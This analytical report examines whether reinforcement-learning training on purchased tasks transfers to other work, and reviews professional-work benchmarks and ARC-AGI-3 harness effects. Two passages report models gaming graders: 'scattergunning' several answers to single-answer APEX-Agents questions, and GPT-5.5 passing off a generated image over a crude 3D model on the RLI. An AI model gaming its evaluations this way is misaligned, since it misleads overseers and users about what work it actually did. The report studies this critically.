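The companies that sell training tasks report much better transfer. In the CoreCraft experiment, Mehta and colleagues at Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights. One pass through the training tasks raised its success rate on the held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%. The model also improved on τ²-Bench's simulated retailer (up 7.4 points), Toolathlon's mix of office and technical tasks (up 6.8) and the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) that tests whether a model can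 correctly issue several software commands at once (up 4.5).

Part of the improvement on Toolathlon was in reliability. Surge ran the benchmark three times. The share of tasks that the model solved at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, while the share it solved all three times nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. The second change may be more useful to an employer, because a person still needs to check a task that a model completes only one time in three.

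Computer-parts support has something in common with other customer service, so better results at another retailer are not very surprising. A later Surge experiment tested whether gains carry over to less similar work. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 tasks of office and general computer work. The tasks fell into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, scheduling and web research, but not software engineering. The model's success rate still rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems from real software projects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

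This looks like transfer to a new occupation, but the training tasks included command-line work, so software projects weren't entirely new to the model. The base model also rarely solved the training tasks even in four attempts, which left reinforcement learning with few successes to learn from. Surge's team therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the improvement in software work may have come from copying this more capable model, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of reinforcement learning. That would matter for the wider argument, because a developer with the most capable model has no better one to copy.

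Mercor's results don't have this complication, because the company used reinforcement learning alone. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks nearly doubled its success rate on APEX-Agents, Mercor's own benchmark of assignments in law, consulting and banking. Mercor tested the model on nothing else in this first experiment. Mercor and its partner Applied Compute then trained GLM-4.7 on roughly 2,000 tasks to produce AC-Small. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports how AC-Small did on several outside tests. On GDPval, which samples professional work from 44 occupations, experts judged its work as good as or better than the work it was compared with 62.7% of the time, up from 55.0%, though this comes from a single run. Its score on Toolathlon rose from 26.5% to 34.6%.

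The most interesting of these tests was APEX, in which the model gets all the files it needs and uses no tools. AC-Small's overall score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%. The model improved most in medicine and law, improved a little in consulting, and got slightly worse in finance. But the training tasks came from law, consulting and corporate finance, and none came from medicine. If the model had mainly been learning the content of each profession, finance should have improved and medicine should have stayed the same. The fall in finance was small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that training in finance made the model worse at it, but the gain in medicine is harder to explain by the subjects the training covered.

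Mercor repeated the experiment in September with two Qwen models and 1,928 tasks. The larger model, with 397 billion weights, improved from 16.11% to 27.29% on APEX-Agents. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor replaced the office tools used in training with a harness that let the model work only through code and files. Both models also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error on two sets of difficult exam questions, which suggests that training changed how the models worked more than what they knew.

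Surge's most recent experiment tests transfer within one field. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. The model improved on all six external programming benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, where the model has to build complete systems over several hours. But SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five. More importantly, four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its training tasks, so Surge can't have designed the tasks to resemble those four.

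### How much of the gain carries over

One way to compare these experiments is to divide the gain on an outside benchmark by the gain on held-out tasks. A result of 100% means the model improved as much on the outside benchmark as on new tasks from the training source. Both figures are available for two of Surge's experiments. The last column of the table shows another measure, the share of the model's original failures that training removed.

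| Training and test | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of held-out gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoreCraft:** held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 | – | 15% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | 65% | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | 60% | 8% |
| BFCL, several commands | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | 40% | 50% |
| BFCL, single commands | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 | 18% | 24% |
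| **Office work:** held-out tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 | – | 19% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 | 55% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 | 33% | 7% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 | 30% | 12% |
| BFCL, version 4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 | 16% | 5% |

By this measure, between a sixth and two-thirds of the gain carried over. The figure was 7 or 8% for the small models that Xi's team trained, and minus 64% for the model that Liu's team trained in WebShop and tested in ALFWorld.

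These shares are only a rough guide, because a percentage point doesn't mean the same thing on every test. GLM 4.6 already issued several commands correctly 91% of the time, so it could gain at most nine points there. It gained four and a half, which removed half of its failures. CoreCraft training removed only 15% of the model's failures on CoreCraft's own held-out tasks, so by this measure the model improved more on the outside test than on the one it had trained for. The Toolathlon result looks good when

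 measured by these shares, but poor when measured by the percentage of failures removed.

The office-work experiment also had just 40 held-out tasks. The model solved four of them before training and eleven afterwards. If it had solved eight instead of eleven, the held-out gain would have been 10 points and the shares would have run from 28% to 96%. Scores on outside benchmarks also vary between tests. In Surge's coding experiment, the untrained model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE when Surge tested it and 31.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. This 4.5-point difference is larger than several of the gains in the table.

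A high share is not enough to do a job, because a job depends on the level of q. After training, these models still failed at about two-thirds or more of the tasks in Toolathlon. Leading models do better, and Surge AI gives the official score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as 55.6%. Toolathlon's tasks are deliberately difficult, and much of the unfamiliar work in an office is easier. But by the calculation in the previous section, a model must succeed at about 98% of unfamiliar tasks to get through nine days in ten without a mistake, and a gain of seven to ten points from one round of training closes only a small part of that gap.

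### Why the results differ

The obvious difference between the two groups of experiments is model size. The academic and Meta teams trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights, while the suppliers mostly used models with more than 100 billion. Comparisons within these studies don't support the idea that gains carry over better in larger models because they have more general abilities for training to strengthen, though none of the studies varied size alone. Xi's two models transferred about equally well. Of Mercor's two models, the one with 35 billion weights carried over more of its gain to the new harness and to Terminal-Bench than the one with 397 billion. Mercor suspects this is because the smaller model had come to rely more on writing code.

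The models' size probably matters less than what they still had to learn. Training raised the WebShop success rate of the smaller of Xi's models from 15% to 88%. A good part of that improvement must have come from learning which commands WebShop accepts and how its pages work, which is no use in a kitchen or a grid world. The suppliers' models could already operate ordinary office tools, so in CoreCraft's training tasks they had less to gain from learning the rules of the simulation and more from doing the work thoroughly. This would explain why the small models gained so much in training and carried so little of it over to unseen tasks.

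The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training. The suppliers trained models on multi-step software tasks and tested them mostly on similar tasks in other software. Surge modelled its office tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, and the model trained on those tasks made its largest gain on an outside test there. Shopping and household chores have less in common. But resemblance can't fully explain the results, because training on ALFWorld hurt performance on SciWorld, which closely resembles it. The gains in medicine and software engineering also came in fields that the training tasks left out.

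Breadth of training tasks is the explanation that would best support Amodei's claim. Surge's office tasks came from 27 categories, while each of Liu's runs used a single simulation. The office-work experiment also provides a little evidence for breadth, since further passes through the same 363 tasks stopped helping and then made the model worse. Surge's researchers suggest that more varied tasks would have helped more than further practice on the old ones. But CoreCraft simulates a single firm and a single kind of job, and the gains from training on it carried over at least as well by the measure above. Neither Surge nor Mercor compared a broad set of tasks with a narrow set of the same size, which would test Amodei's claim directly. Surge attributes some of CoreCraft's transfer to its realism, but it didn't test this either, and Liu's results give some reason to doubt it.

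The companies that ran these experiments, Surge and Mercor, also sell training tasks, and a customer will pay more for tasks that improve a model at everything. They chose the outside benchmarks and decided which results to publish. The abstract of the CoreCraft paper lists three of the four gains on outside benchmarks and omits the smallest. This doesn't make the figures wrong. Surge says the office results come from one training run, claims no statistical significance for them, and says it tried only the six benchmarks reported in the coding study. Mercor has published its September training script, the trained models and test records so that others can check its results. Until someone does, the independent evidence comes mainly from small models in simple environments, where transfer was weak or negative.

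The suppliers' own explanation attributes the gains to better working habits. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) argues that long tasks in any field require a worker to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep track of findings, remember the original requirements and check the result. Practice on long office tasks could improve all of these habits without teaching anything about software. In one Toolathlon task, for example, the model had to calculate what share of clicks led to a view of an online store. The untrained model divided the numbers the wrong way round and got rates above 100%. The trained model first worked out the order of events and then divided correctly.

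Examples like this are easy to cherry-pick, and Surge's researchers looked mainly at tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained one passed. Their counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems are better evidence. Although nobody had trained it to do any of this in software projects, the office-trained model ran a formal test of its work in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, reread less of what it had already seen, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416.

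The coding experiment fits this explanation. When the untrained Kimi model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, it wrote a feature with 20 requirements almost perfectly but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model followed the instructions and put them in the right place. Mercor's medical gains were similar. In a diagnostic write-up, the untrained model recommended the right kinds of test but left out details such as some of the veins to scan, while AC-Small included them. The untrained model had the necessary knowledge in all of these cases.

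Some of the improvement may come simply from the model learning to finish its work. During the office training, Surge gave low-scoring attempts a little credit for using several tools and finishing normally. The model went from solving none of Toolathlon's office tasks to solving 16.5%, and part of that gain may be because it now wrote the required file before it stopped. This makes the model more useful, but a developer can make this change only once.

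The same may be true of better habits in general. A model that already tests its work and rereads its instructions will gain less from further tasks that reward those habits. Kimi K2.7 Code still improved even though its developer had already specialised it for programming, so the limit may be some way off. If habits account for most of the transfer, practice on a limited list of tasks can raise q across many kinds of work, and Patel was too pessimistic about transfer in December. But careful habits are most useful to a worker who already has the facts or can look them up. In the week of the bad power supplies, a support agent with good habits would be more likely to notice that forty complaints share a cause, but it would still have to find out who at the shop can stop the shipments.

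## Benchmarks built from professional work

Most of the outside tests in those experiments involve programming, customer service or operating software. Three benchmarks take their tasks from a wider range of professional work. Mercor used two of them, OpenAI's GDPval and its own APEX-Agents, to test the models it trained. The third, the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, consists of freelance projects. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed all three for Epoch AI in February, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

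### Where the tasks come from

To build GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one task, the model works as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a prospective client as an Excel file. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, but has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

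Professionals took about seven hours per GDPval task on average. To grade a model, experts compare its work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call a tie. Brand and Burnham count wins and ties together, so a score of 50% means experts judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's half the time.

Mercor built APEX-Agents by having professionals act out whole projects (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers took on roles such as partner or associate for 5 to 10 days. They emailed each other, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, while one expert on each project played the customer. Each project became a "world", a simulated workplace with programs such as mail, chat and spreadsheets, and 166 files on average. The experts then wrote 480 tasks set in 33 of these worlds.

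The model gets a short instruction and access to the world, but no web search. In one task, it must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The files include details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, but also material about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere. Most tasks require a written answer, while 58 of the 480 require a new or edited file. As in CoreCraft, a second language model checks the result against an expert's criteria, about four per task, and the result passes only if it meets all of them.

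The experts estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours per task, which Epoch rounds to two. When other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, they needed 1.4 hours on average.

The projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are the most realistic, because freelancers had already completed them for clients on the platform Upwork. The organisers paid the freelancers an average of $41 for each project. In total, 358 freelancers took part, and the organisers kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected. One brief asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the product's features, using only pictures of the earbuds from different angles. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. The average is 29 hours, but the median is only 11.5 because a minority of projects took much longer.

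Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They must be able to judge the result by looking or listening, so the RLI contains a lot of design, animation and audio work and little of the work that banks or law firms do.

### How the scores have moved

Scores on all three benchmarks have risen a great deal since Brand and Burnham's review. The newest figures for GDPval and APEX-Agents come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, as of November 2026. The newest RLI figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026. Other things besides the models also changed between measurements.

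| Benchmark | Top score, February 2026 | Newest top score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Public tasks only, an AI grader, a different kind of score |
| APEX-Agents | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Half as many tasks, clearer tasks, a new grader, repaired tools |
| RLI | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | Better tools, more time, larger budgets |

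Mercor has also shown Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents. Neither that score nor Carbon's is directly comparable with the 30%, because Mercor replaced the benchmark in September. According to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), the company kept 80 tasks from each of the three fields and had experts check them three times. Where a task had been ambiguous, they added the missing information to the world's files. Mercor also changed the grading model and installed software that the models had often tried to use. Bennett and colleagues report that clearer tasks raised scores overall, so some of the rise from 30% is not due to better models.

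Scores on the new version can be compared with each other. Claude Fable 5.1, the leader in September, passed 68.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon now passes 84.2%. The failure rate therefore fell by about half in about two months.

The GDPval figures are even less comparable. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor runs 213 of the public tasks, has Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade the results and reports the average mark. An average mark of 88.3% doesn't mean that experts would rank the model's work level with a professional's 88% of the time. Newer models also benefit from hindsight. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though it were still to come, but a model can now look up what happened.

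An AI grader can distort scores substantially, as one built for the RLI did. The Center for AI Safety tuned it to agree, on average, with human evaluators' verdicts on four earlier systems, but it accepted 17.9% of the newer GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI grader wasn't good at operating that kind of software. The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so Mercor's GDPval scores are probably more reliable for comparing models than for judging how good any of them is.

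The RLI has the cleanest comparison of the three, since people still grade the work and the projects are the same. Models have gone from completing one project in 24 to nearly one in six. Part of the gain comes from a better set-up. The organisers now give a model up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also run a second AI agent that criticises each draft until it accepts one or the budget runs out. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% in this set-up with a budget of $50 per project. Fable 5 reached 15.8% with $150, which the organisers say it needed because it costs more to run.

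The RLI's scores are still far below GDPval's. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compared the two when GDPval's top score was 47%, suggested that detailed instructions make GDPval's tasks easier, whereas real clients leave a lot unsaid. The difference in subject matter probably matters at least as much, because models are generally worse at images, video and sound than at text.

### Training for the test

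Practice on similar tasks can bring a public benchmark inside coverage, and APEX-Agents is particularly exposed. Mercor published all 480 original tasks, and the 240 revised ones in *APEX-Agents 1.1*, with their grading criteria and model answers, though it forbids anyone to train on them. (In *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor describes the entire dataset as open but also answers a common question by saying that the full set stays private.) Developers can also buy similar tasks legitimately. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks made by the same network of experts and advertises training data alongside its benchmark scores. Its own experiments showed that such training works.

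The same people write the tasks Mercor sells and the tasks in APEX-Agents, so most of the benchmark counts as covered for any developer that buys enough from Mercor. Developers don't publish what they buy, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise to 84% comes from coverage and how much from transfer.

There is one sign that models had adapted to this style of grading. In July, Mercor discovered that some were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The original grader checked only whether the right answer was present, so extra wrong answers didn't lower the score. For example, a banker valuing a company picks either the mean or the median of comparable deals, but a model could present both and pass. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning" and don't say what caused it, but reinforcement learning with criteria of this kind would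 reward it. In version 1.1, the grader gives no credit for such answers. Some older models lost more than 20 points after the change, even though the instructions warned against this, while most of the newest lost none.

### Newly written tasks

A model can't have memorised the answers to tasks written after it was trained. Mercor has written 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval and reports models' scores on them alongside their scores on the public tasks. The table combines Mercor's November figures with some it published earlier.

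| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% | 9.5 |

Every model scores lower on the new tasks, but those tasks may be harder. The differences between models are more informative because all the models faced the same tasks. Grok 4.6 scores 7.4 points higher than Fable 5 on the public tasks but 3.5 points lower on the new ones. We would expect this if Grok's training had been closer to the public tasks, though there are so few new tasks that some of the change could be due to chance.

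A similar comparison for programming is clearer. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software problems, Mercor scores Fable 5 at 95.9% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 77.8%. On 50 new problems, both score 78.7%. Fable 5's 18-point lead disappeared, and the new problems don't seem to be harder, since Terra did about as well on them as on the old ones. Public scores can apparently overstate some models' ability by a lot.

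In the GDPval table, Anthropic's score rose by 3.8 points on the public tasks but by 16.9 on the new ones between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, assuming that Mercor left the new tasks unchanged. This is good news for developers, because memorised answers can't explain the larger gain on the new tasks. Training on tasks from the same experts could explain it, however. If Anthropic bought such tasks, Mercor's new ones are effectively held-out tasks, so they measure success on trained kinds of work (p), not on the rest (q).

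Measuring q requires work from a source unrelated to the training tasks. The RLI comes closer to this, since real clients commissioned its projects and the organisers keep 230 of the 240 private. But a developer can still train a model on 3D modelling or animation without seeing any of the projects.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models more directly, on tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. When the researchers' colleague Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. Probably no supplier builds practice tasks around Epoch's house style, so the new scores are some evidence that skills transfer to an unfamiliar workplace. They are weaker evidence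 of transfer to new kinds of work, because developers surely train models on research and design.

If developers added one skill at a time and little carried over, models should improve suddenly at whatever was trained and hardly at all elsewhere. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found little sign of this. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, and found that models improved steadily across a broad range of work. This fits Amodei's view better than Patel's, though training that covered most of those tasks would produce the same pattern. The study also included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do.

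Progress on the RLI looks patchier. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not fail more often at projects that take people longer. In minutes, models finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or test a computer game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. So whether a model succeeds depends heavily on the kind of work. Patel would expect that, and it is a reason not to assume that the broad progress on text extends to everything people do at a computer.

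### From tasks to jobs

When Mercor launched APEX-Agents in January, the best model passed 24% of the tasks. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) concluded in *Introducing APEX-Agents* that "No model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end." The low score no longer supports that conclusion, but Brand and Burnham made a different argument that would apply even to a model that scored 100%.

They object that the tasks are too self-contained. All three benchmarks give the model one instruction and grade one set of results. At work, people ask what the client really wants, show a draft and revise it after getting comments. The RLI excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. In APEX-Agents, an expert played the customer while the team built the world, but the model can't ask that person anything. The tasks also leave out most of the policies, plans and office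 politics that an employee has to keep in mind.

Version 1.1 of APEX-Agents tests a small part of this. Mercor put some of the customer's or firm's preferences in emails and other documents and told the models that they might find useful information there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%. Kimi K3 succeeded much more often on the tasks where it did search. This gives some support to Amodei's argument that a model could work out from old material what a video editor knows about a client's taste, as long as it searches that material. But Mercor's experts made sure that the answer was in the files, and Patel's argument is about things that nobody wrote down.

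The benchmarks also cover only part of a professional's working time. Before writing the tasks, Mercor surveyed 227 people (92 lawyers, 77 management consultants and 58 financial analysts) with almost 11 years of experience on average. Vidgen and colleagues report that respondents spent 47% of their time on core activities. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and activities they considered unproductive. Mercor used the respondents' descriptions of their core activities to design its tasks. If the tasks represented that work perfectly, a success rate of 84% would correspond to about 40% of working time.

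The other 53% may still be open to automation. Models can already write emails and fill in forms, and some meetings exist only because several people have to share the work. Respondents also estimated the figure themselves, and Mercor recruited all of them from its own marketplace. The survey does show that APEX-Agents leaves out more than half of what these people do at work.

Even within core work, a model's success depends on the kind of output it has to produce. Mercor also runs Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,749 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey that call for finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon passes 82.4% of APEX-Agents tasks but only 27.4% of Harvey LAB tasks, though it is the best model listed on Harvey LAB. The tasks and graders differ in other ways too, but most APEX-Agents tasks require only a written answer, and a complete legal document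 probably gives a model many more chances to make a mistake.

An employer would also care about consistency. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model when Mercor introduced version 1.1, and it passed only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. On some tasks, a model found the relevant messages on one attempt and didn't look for them on the next.

Even so, Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on these benchmarks to be more useful, mainly because people can delegate isolated tasks to them. If models did nearly all of these tasks well, professionals would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, assigning work and checking it, as programmers who use coding agents already do. That would change many jobs greatly, even if it fully automated none of them.

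The scores may also understate what models can do, because the testers sometimes limited their time or gave them poor tools. The first RLI tests had a one-hour time limit. Models that used a desktop had to work on Linux, where Photoshop isn't available. Those that worked through typed commands relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. In APEX-Agents, models had to learn dozens of special commands for tasks they could probably have done more easily by writing code. Brand and Burnham suspected that an ordinary coding agent would have scored higher.

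Better tools didn't always help, though. The RLI's organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, and it still completed only about 4% of the projects. Fable 5 scored much higher, but its tools had been improved further, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the tools. Mercor's choice of tasks may have lowered scores as well. Its experts could try a draft task on leading models and revise it until it was difficult enough, so the original tasks may have been harder for models than the ordinary work of a bank or law firm.

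The model starts every task afresh, as in CoreCraft, so none of the benchmarks measures improvement with experience. APEX-Agents' original worlds contained an average of about 15 tasks each. A junior consultant who did all 15 tasks in one world would know by the third which spreadsheet was out of date and how the partner liked figures rounded. Newer benchmarks that simulate a full working day are more like a job in this respect.

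## Tests of learning a new task during use

Gaps in a model's training would matter less if the model got better at unfamiliar work by doing it, as a new employee does. Nobody would have to foresee the bad batch of power supplies if the model could work out how to handle it and remember the solution next time.

### How a model can learn after release

In-context learning depends entirely on the model's current input. The software that runs a model builds this input from the instructions, any files and whatever has happened in the session so far, and the model computes each new word from all of it. If a supervisor at the computer-parts shop writes that customers return faulty parts for free, the model can apply the rule to the next ticket because the sentence is still in its input. When the session ends, the software starts a new input without the rule. The rule can also be lost during a session,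 because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the software has to cut or summarise the oldest part.

The model can carry some of this over by writing what it has found out in a file before the session ends. The software then puts the file, or the relevant part of it, into the next session's input. Developers often call such a file a skill when it contains instructions for a kind of task. Anything the model didn't write down is lost, and the notes take up room in the input. Zhu, Yu and colleagues point out in *Skill0.5* (2026) that models can reason less well and follow instructions less reliably as these files fill the input, especially in long tasks.

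The developer can also keep training the model on what it does at work. An update to the weights persists between sessions and takes up no room in the input. But it may damage other abilities, as training on WebShop did in Liu's experiments, and today's methods need many attempts. CoreCraft's training took 16,000 attempts, whereas a support agent usually gets one attempt at a complaint. A trained habit is also harder to revise than a note. If the shop changes its returns policy, someone can correct a note in a minute, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a model may fail to follow a new instruction that contradicts what it learned in training.

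### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, tests how well a player learns something new within one session. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and describes its design in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise only explains how to reply.

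The designers left words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games, so knowledge of the world is little help. They also checked that the games differed from each other, and considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

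The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a good human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the tester gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only one-fifteenth of the total.

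Counting actions matters because a program can finish many levels without learning anything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the situations it has reached and explores the map systematically. On a six-game preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels and came third on the private leaderboard, far ahead of agents built on the leading language models.

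When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human standard, would have scored 6.7%, so Opus 4.6 was failing almost immediately. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported its score as 0.25%, because the foundation at first compared models with the second-best of ten testers and later chose an easier standard.) By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context.

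A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human standard would score about 63%, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't necessarily mean that it failed at more than a third of the games.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it if at least two finished all its levels, so an ordinary person may not be able to solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, and its estimate accompanies results on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. But ARC Prize itself found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement of Astra that the model was "effectively reaching human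 parity on the benchmark". At least in games like these, a model can learn an unfamiliar task about as efficiently as an ordinary person can.

### What the harness keeps

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points although the model and the games are the same, so the difference must come from what the harness lets the model keep between moves.

OpenAI had investigated this in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Sol wrote out private reasoning before each move, and the standard harness discarded it afterwards. Sol could still see a list of past moves and its own brief comments on them, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness began dropping the oldest moves too. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old history instead of cutting it off. Without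 any retraining, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's second harness for Astra, the "provider adapter", does much the same. The table gives the scores, and the cost of each run in brackets, at four settings for how much the model reasons before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
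| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

More reasoning helps Astra a lot on the standard harness but hardly at all on the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The most likely explanation is that Astra spends much of its effort on the standard harness recovering what it had already worked out. This would also explain why Astra used about half as many tokens with the adapter on games it solved both ways.

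The 99.9% is the better guide to how much Astra can learn in a session, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products, and an office that used Astra would probably have both. Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them. For comparing Astra with models that took the test in the same way, the 62.7% is better. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness, which greatly exaggerates the progress between the two models.

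The standard harness also provides some evidence about written notes, because it leaves the model in roughly the position of an employee who remembers nothing but has a notebook. Astra took good notes. ARC Prize found that it described the rules of a game in a compact shorthand of its own, and *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example that records the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Even so, at maximum effort Astra scored 36 points lower with this harness than when it kept its reasoning. This gives some support to Patel's view that notes are a poor substitute for experience.

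But compaction also produces a kind of notes by replacing a long history with a summary, and Astra lost very little when it used both settings together. Better notes might close most of the gap. Most of the games also take people only minutes to finish, so neither harness tests whether a summary would still be good enough after six months.

### Whether developers trained for the test

A developer could have prepared Astra for this type of game, and the foundation believes something similar happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. In those, the player works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles are really new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites its test of Google's Gemini 3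 Deep Think. It gave the model the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does.

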